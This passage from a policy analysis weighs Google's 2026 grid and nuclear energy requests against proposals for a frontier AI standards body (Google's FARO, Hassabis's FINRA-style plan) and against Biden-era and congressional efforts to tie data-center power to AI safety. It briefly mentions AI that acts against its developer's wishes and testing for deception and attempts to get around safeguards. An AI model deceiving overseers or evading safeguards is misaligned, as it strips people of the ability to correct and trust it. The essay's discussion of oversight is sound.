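Google's energy requests would leave most of this pressure unchanged. They would give American developers more electricity without requiring any of them to be more careful, and most of the new power plants would open after 2030. Faster grid connections could have an effect sooner by helping every American developer speed up at once, which would leave less time for safety research but wouldn't change who is ahead. Google has made one proposal that could ease the pressure, its June 2026 plan for a frontier AI regulatory organization (FARO), but it keeps that plan separate from its energy requests.

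### Four tests

An energy request could ease the pressure in several ways. It could hold Google's rivals to the same rules as Google, so that no company falls behind by being cautious. It could make a developer's access to electricity depend on its safety work. It could widen the American lead over China instead of speeding everyone up, or it could make an agreement with China easier to reach.

| Requests | Do they bind rivals? | Does power depend on safety? | Effect on the US lead | Effect on an agreement with China |
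|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid and permitting | No, rivals benefit too | No | All American developers speed up, with a small gain over China | None directly, but race framing could do harm |
| Firm generation | No, rivals benefit too | No | Little before 2030 | None directly |
| Cost commitments | Yes, if Congress makes them law, but only on electricity costs | No | None over China; an advantage for rich companies at home | None |

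Google's grid and permitting requests would not constrain any AI developer, because all developers could benefit from them. A new transmission line would serve OpenAI's data centers as readily as Google's. Power already comes with conditions, such as the Texas rule on cutting off large data centers in an emergency, but these protect the grid and its other customers and do not require developers to show that the AI they run is safe.

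Google's nuclear contracts reserve some electricity for Google, but any company could use the loans, tax credits and faster licensing that Google has requested. Few of those nuclear plants will be running by 2030.

Google also wants Congress to write the ratepayer protection pledge into law, the only one of its energy requests that would bind its rivals. Every developer would then have to pay for its own power and grid upgrades. That would hardly slow any of them, since electricity is about 5 percent of a data center's cost. But a company that already meets a requirement voluntarily is better off if its competitors have to meet it too, and the same reasoning applies to safety.

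None of the requests threatens China directly. The arguments for them could harm an agreement more than the requests themselves. In his July 2025 permitting order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), President Trump promised industrial plans to "vault the United States further into the lead". Google's written requests contain no such language, but Ruth Porat's 2026 comparison of Chinese and American power lines comes closer.

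### Three views of more power

People who disagree about the AI buildout as a whole offer three ways to judge Google's requests.

One view is that Google's energy requests are ordinary infrastructure policy. The Berkeley Lab expects data centers to account for only about a third of the growth in electricity use by 2030, so the country needs most of these measures anyway. Google DeepMind's researchers expected enough power for the largest training runs without these measures. David Turk, the former deputy energy secretary, came close to this view when he urged Congress both to power data centers quickly and to confront AI's risks. The view fits long-range grid planning and new reactors best, and Trump's permitting order less well because it singles out AI data centers.

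Opponents of the buildout believe that more electricity intensifies the race. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez want to stop data-center construction until Congress passes safety laws. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sanders' office, calls this "a reasonable pause to the development of AI". Their best argument is that governments can hold back permits and grid connections, but have much less say over what a data center's owner does with it once it is running. A government that provides electricity without conditions therefore gives up some of its bargaining power. In Gan's model of three competing companies, more compute for all of them also shortens the time before AI surpasses human scientists.

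However, a pause on American construction might just move some of it abroad, since American companies can still ship advanced chips to data centers in countries such as Malaysia. Some of the extra compute from new data centers would also go to safety research.

Others think more electricity protects a country's lead in AI, and that a secure lead gives it time to wait for its safety research to catch up. Anthropic comes closest to this position. It asked for at least 50 GW for the American AI industry by 2028, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since called for a coordinated slowdown. In a public discussion summarized in Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI*, Amodei said rivalry between countries prevents such a slowdown, and compared selling advanced chips to China with "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea".

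By a rough calculation, the grid requests could add one to four months to the American lead, depending on how much AI capacity the country already has. Suppose they let American developers run 10 GW more than they otherwise would. Added to the roughly 22.5 GW the country had in late 2025, that is 44 percent more compute. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given result every eight months, the extra power is worth about four months of progress. Added to 100 GW in 2030, the same 10 GW is worth about one month. Both estimates assume that developers have the chips and money to use the power.

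A gain of that size could disappear quickly. In July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3, which almost equaled the top OpenAI and Anthropic models much sooner than many people had expected, according to *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026). The gain would also go to several American companies, moving each slightly further ahead of China but not of the others. A developer that wanted to spend four months on testing would therefore still have to worry about its American rivals. More power can give these companies time to be cautious only if something stops them from using up their lead over China by racing each other.

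### How the FARO would work

In its June white paper, Google proposes the FARO, an industry-funded body, to address that problem. A federal agency would supervise the FARO and could overrule it. Every company that had developed a frontier model would become a member. At first, a model would count as "frontier" if it was trained with at least 10^26 arithmetic operations. Later, the definition would depend on what a model can do, mainly whether it could meaningfully help with cyberattacks or give expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

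Until common standards exist, each developer would publish its own safety framework, setting out levels of risk and the safeguards for each, protection for unreleased models, and a plan for serious incidents. An independent auditor would check each year that the developer had followed its framework, and before each major release the developer would attest to the FARO that it had done so. Once the FARO had adopted its own standards, auditors could test the models against them.

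Google's first example of such a body is the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which writes reliability rules for the power grid under FERC's supervision. Such rules were voluntary for utilities when a blackout in 2003 cut power to about 50 million people. Congress responded in 2005 with a law that made the rules enforceable.

A common rule could reduce a race to the bottom among American developers because careful companies would no longer be at a disadvantage. Suppose two companies are level and a full set of safety tests takes 30 days. If only one tests, it releases its model a month after its rival and loses customers. Requiring both to test would keep them level. Companies can survive a delay of that length. Google announced Gemini 3.5 Pro in May 2026 and still hadn't released it on July 21, reportedly because it wasn't good enough at coding, Kahn wrote.

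The FARO could also strengthen Google DeepMind's safety policy, which lets the company accept weaker protection against theft if other developers of similar models do no better. If the FARO required strong protection from every member, Google could no longer justify weaker protection by pointing to an American rival.

But the first stage would do little of this. A company with a weak framework could pass an audit that checks whether it followed that framework. The audit reports would be confidential, so competitors would get little reassurance about each other. Google also leaves it unclear how binding the system would be. The paper compares the FARO to organizations that enforce binding rules on their members, but Walker, in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (2026), called the audits "voluntary", which would let the careless rival that worries Google DeepMind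 opt out.

The FARO's scope is also narrower than Google DeepMind's concerns. The dangerous abilities Google names are ones a malicious user could exploit, whereas Google DeepMind also worries about AI that acts against its developer's wishes. The checks come mainly before a public release, but a company can use a powerful model internally to speed up its own research long before that. Nothing in the proposal limits how fast members develop AI or how much compute they use, so a company could pass every audit and still use all of its new electricity to get ahead of its competitors.

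### What Demis Hassabis has said about pace

Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a stronger version. About three weeks after Google published its paper, he wrote in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that developers are "locked in an extremely intense, multilayered commercial and geopolitical race". He thinks people can solve AI's technical risks if they take enough time, but that they currently aren't taking it. In the June paper, the race is a reason for the FARO's board to weigh speed against safety, whereas Hassabis sees it as the reason there is too little time for safety.

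Hassabis wants an American standards body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organization that regulates stockbrokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission. Its board would include independent experts and people from the open-source community. At first, developers would voluntarily share models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, every frontier model would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. The tests could check for signs of deception and attempts to get around safeguards, which would cover some of what the FARO paper leaves out.

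Hassabis also suggests that the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers "if deemed necessary". Google's paper does not give the FARO that power. A coordinated slowdown is the part of either proposal most relevant to the energy requests, because a developer has less to gain from extra compute when all of its rivals are slowing down too. Hassabis doesn't make that connection, and his essay doesn't discuss data centers' electricity needs.

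Hassabis's other statements in 2026 are consistent with the essay. Sanders's bill quotes him as saying he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies had also paused. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Hassabis said the details needed work but the "direction is correct", according to Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). On December 1 he backed a statement on AI by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham. Sina's *谷歌DeepMind哈萨比斯力挺英国首相，呼吁全球共管AI风险* (2026) reported him as saying that development was accelerating, and that human oversight and regularly updated safety standards were essential.

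In none of these statements does he offer to slow down alone, which would cost Google far more than calling for a joint slowdown.

### Support for a standards body, and criticism of it

Hassabis's proposal drew support from across an often divided industry. Microsoft's chief executive endorsed it, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser and usually an opponent of technology regulation, preferred it to direct government regulation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan, Kahn wrote, citing Bloomberg. Hassabis hoped to have the body operating before the end of 2026, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

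The effort then moved away from government. In mid-September, OpenAI confirmed that the big AI companies were working on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Gold (2026) reported in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta advised Trump against the idea. Stan (2026) reported in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that by late September the three companies, which had first wanted federal oversight, were planning their own "Standards Authority for Frontier AI". By early December, Congress had not given any such body legal force.

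A private association can't bind a company that stays out, and one capable holdout is enough to bring back the fear of being overtaken. Meta signed the White House's safety accord in September, but that accord is also voluntary.

Kahn cites Senator Elizabeth Warren's complaint that FINRA favors the brokerages that fund it. FINRA can label brokerages as high-risk to warn investors, but it didn't label any in the first year that it had this power, although a consulting firm found at least 13 that deserved the label. A former head of enforcement said some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine of several million dollars than to comply. Such fines would matter even less to AI companies, so a regulator would need the power to hold back a model. Alphabet, for example, plans to spend about $200 billion on capital projects in 2026, and a $10 million fine would equal less than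 half an hour of that spending.

Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, draws a similar lesson from finance, that a self-regulating body can do a narrow job but can't replace public oversight. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who now works on safety, saw practical reasons to start with voluntary tests but asked for a precise timetable for making them mandatory. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) makes the same demand of a related offer from AI executives to the leaders of the major democracies, and adds the condition that governments and civil society help write the standards.

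Another fear is that the largest companies will write rules that only they can afford to follow. According to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026), OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security teams for a complicated certification process, and startups do not. Hassabis would exempt any model below the frontier, which helps small companies until their models reach it. Fewer competitors might even reduce the pressure to cut corners, since adding teams usually raises the danger in Armstrong's race model. But the public would then depend on a few companies that helped choose their own regulator.

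### Why these rules reach China only indirectly

An American regulator can influence Chinese developers mainly by controlling their access to American customers. Under Hassabis's plan, a Chinese company would eventually have to pass the same tests as Google to offer a frontier model in the United States. Google also suggests reciprocity agreements, under which other countries would automatically accept a model that the FARO had verified. If many countries signed, a Chinese company that wanted to sell abroad would have more reason to meet the standards.

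A company that sells only in China could ignore American AI standards. Kahn points out that a government building AI for its military could ignore them too, and warns that its model could still endanger people everywhere. Models that anyone can download are also hard to control at the border. China has its own plans for AI governance. In July President Xi Jinping promoted open-source AI and a Chinese-backed World AI Cooperation Organization, so his government is unlikely to accept an American body as the world's standard-setter.

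The pressure from China would therefore remain even if the FARO worked well at home. Easing it would take an agreement between the two governments, and there is some evidence that Chinese officials share the concern behind one. Xi called in 2026 for measures to "forestall loss of control", according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). (The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, favors an international halt to the development of superintelligence and collected these statements to show that China is willing to talk.)

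MIRI also quotes Xi calling for a global governance framework based on consensus, and for systems to monitor AI, give early warning and respond to emergencies. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* notes that China has paid more attention to AI's risks as frontier models have advanced, and has moved safety up its policy agenda. *Beyond the AI race*, from CISS, a research center at Tsinghua University in Beijing, lists loss of control among the dangers of frontier AI and argues that the US and China should discuss safety standards and crisis communication even while they compete.

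None of these statements commits a Chinese developer to slowing down, but they are some evidence against the claim that China would race ahead whatever the United States did. Much of the case against American restraint depends on that claim.

An agreement could start with a narrow issue. ChinaFile suggests biosecurity, since neither government wants a terrorist group to make a biological weapon with AI. A broad slowdown would be much harder, perhaps harder than the nuclear treaties of the Cold War, according to an expert cited in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026). Google's energy requests would not affect a narrow agreement such as one on biosecurity, but they could hinder a broad one if Washington came to see each new power plant as a way to beat China.

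### Power and safety on separate pages

Google's June paper covers both safety and electricity but doesn't connect them. It puts the FARO in the half on frontier AI and energy in the half on "widely-deployed AI", alongside child safety, copyright and privacy. On the energy page, Google says a responsible data center should bring new power, pay its own costs and support its community, but sets no condition on the models that run there.

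There is a case for keeping energy legislation and AI safety rules separate. Many data centers store hospital records or run online banking, and nobody needs to audit those for dangerous AI. A grid bill with an AI safety clause might also lose votes and delay both. But the largest new sites don't fit neatly into either half of the paper, because a company can use the same gigawatt of power to answer everyday questions and to train a frontier model.

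Gregory Gondwe, who teaches journalism and media at the University of Alabama, criticizes the division itself, arguing in *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* (2026) that Google is helping to define which harms deserve a new regulator. Cyberattacks and biological weapons get one, while slower harms, such as automated management at work or the loss of readers at local newspapers, mostly remain under existing law, which focuses on one identifiable act and one responsible party.

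Gondwe especially objects to Google's idea that the FARO's board should weigh safety against speed in a global race. He argues that the regulator must be free to hold back a system that nobody yet knows enough about. But once speed is a national priority, people can portray caution as a threat to American competitiveness, and a company's release schedule becomes part of the national interest. This puts competitive pressure inside the institution that is supposed to relieve it, which is the most serious flaw in Google's wording. To guard against this, Gondwe wants a public-interest majority on the FARO's board, funding required by law, public summaries of audits, and limits on officials moving between the regulator and the companies.

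He also argues that when Google presents the electricity grid its business needs as a national project, it becomes harder to tell what serves the public from what serves Google. He asks who measures the local costs and who enforces the company's promises. He does not propose that access to power should depend on AI safety, so his criticism would still apply if Google paid everything it owed.

### The January 2025 order that linked them

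Six days before he left office, President Biden tied data-center sites to AI security. In *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), he told the Defense and Energy Departments to each find, if possible, at least three federal sites where companies could build data centers able to train leading AI models. The companies were to aim for full operation by the end of 2027, with enough new clean power to match the data centers' electricity use hour by hour.

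The departments were to put three safety and security terms in the leases:

- **Security.** Companies had to follow government standards for cyber, supply-chain and physical security, including protection for model weights.
- **Evaluation.** Companies had to sign an agreement with the AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, to help evaluate models for national-security and other significant risks.
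- **Repeated assessment.** Companies had to work with the government, where appropriate, on regular assessments of what their models meant for national security.

The departments also had to consider each applicant's proposed safety and security measures when choosing winners, so a developer could have improved its chances of getting a site by proposing better measures.

These terms were weaker than a license. Companies had to cooperate with evaluations, but the order did not give the institute power to block a model that did badly. The order also covered few places. Six 1 GW sites would have been about 5 percent of the data-center capacity that BloombergNEF expects in the United States in 2030, and a company could avoid the terms by building on private land. However, the evaluations applied to any model that a company developed, ran or stored at a site, so one training run there could have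 brought its leading model under the agreement even if the company served users from elsewhere.

Biden wrote that competitors were already "racing to take the lead" in AI, and he wanted American data centers built quickly. A policy can therefore treat AI as a race and still include safety conditions. A government that fears a rival still has reasons to protect its best models from theft and find out what they can do.

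Trump revoked the order about six months later, in one sentence of his own order on data-center permits. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) said Biden's order would have burdened projects on federal land with "pages of DEI and climate requirements". It did not object to the security and evaluation terms, but the revocation removed those too, and Trump's order has nothing equivalent. The testing institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has also struggled. Kahn reported that its director resigned in July 2026 after about three months and that observers believed it had lost influence within the administration.

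### Other ways to make power depend on safety

The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill of March 2026 would go much further than Biden did. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* would ban building or upgrading AI data centers until Congress had passed laws that require the government to approve AI products before release, protect jobs, electricity bills and the environment, and let local communities reject projects. The bill covers sites that companies use for AI at scale and most others above 20 MW that have the dense racks or liquid cooling AI chips need. It would also ban exports of AI computing hardware to countries without comparable laws, to keep the work from moving overseas.

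The bill was unlikely to advance in either chamber, according to WRTV's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026). It would also do little to reward a company for being careful, because the ban would apply equally to the safest and most reckless developers, and both would have to wait for Congress. Existing data centers could keep running, so the companies with the most compute, including Google, would keep their advantage over newcomers.

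Setting a safety condition for each developer would change the incentives more directly. Suppose two companies each ask the grid operator for 500 MW, and the one that has passed an independent safety audit gets its power two years earlier. Precautions normally slow a company down, but here they would also bring it more compute. Companies would have a reason to compete on safety, as long as the audit was hard to pass without taking those precautions.

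The government could attach such a condition to the support in Trump's permitting order. The order offers loans, grants, tax incentives and purchase agreements to projects including data centers that need more than 100 MW of new power. The condition could then reach private land, where most data centers stand, and would affect far more sites than Biden's leases. Congress could also attach it to the faster reviews that Google wants in a permitting law.

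Attaching AI safety conditions to grid connections would be difficult in practice. Grid operators have no expertise in AI safety, and FERC's job is to keep power rates fair and the grid reliable, so it would probably need new authority from Congress. The company that applies for a connection is often a landlord whose tenants train the models. Developers could also avoid the queue by installing their own gas turbines, as xAI did in Memphis. Federal loans raise a similar problem. NextEra borrowed the money for the Duane Arnold reactor, and Google will buy most of the power, so a safety condition on the loan could have reached Google only through its contract with NextEra.
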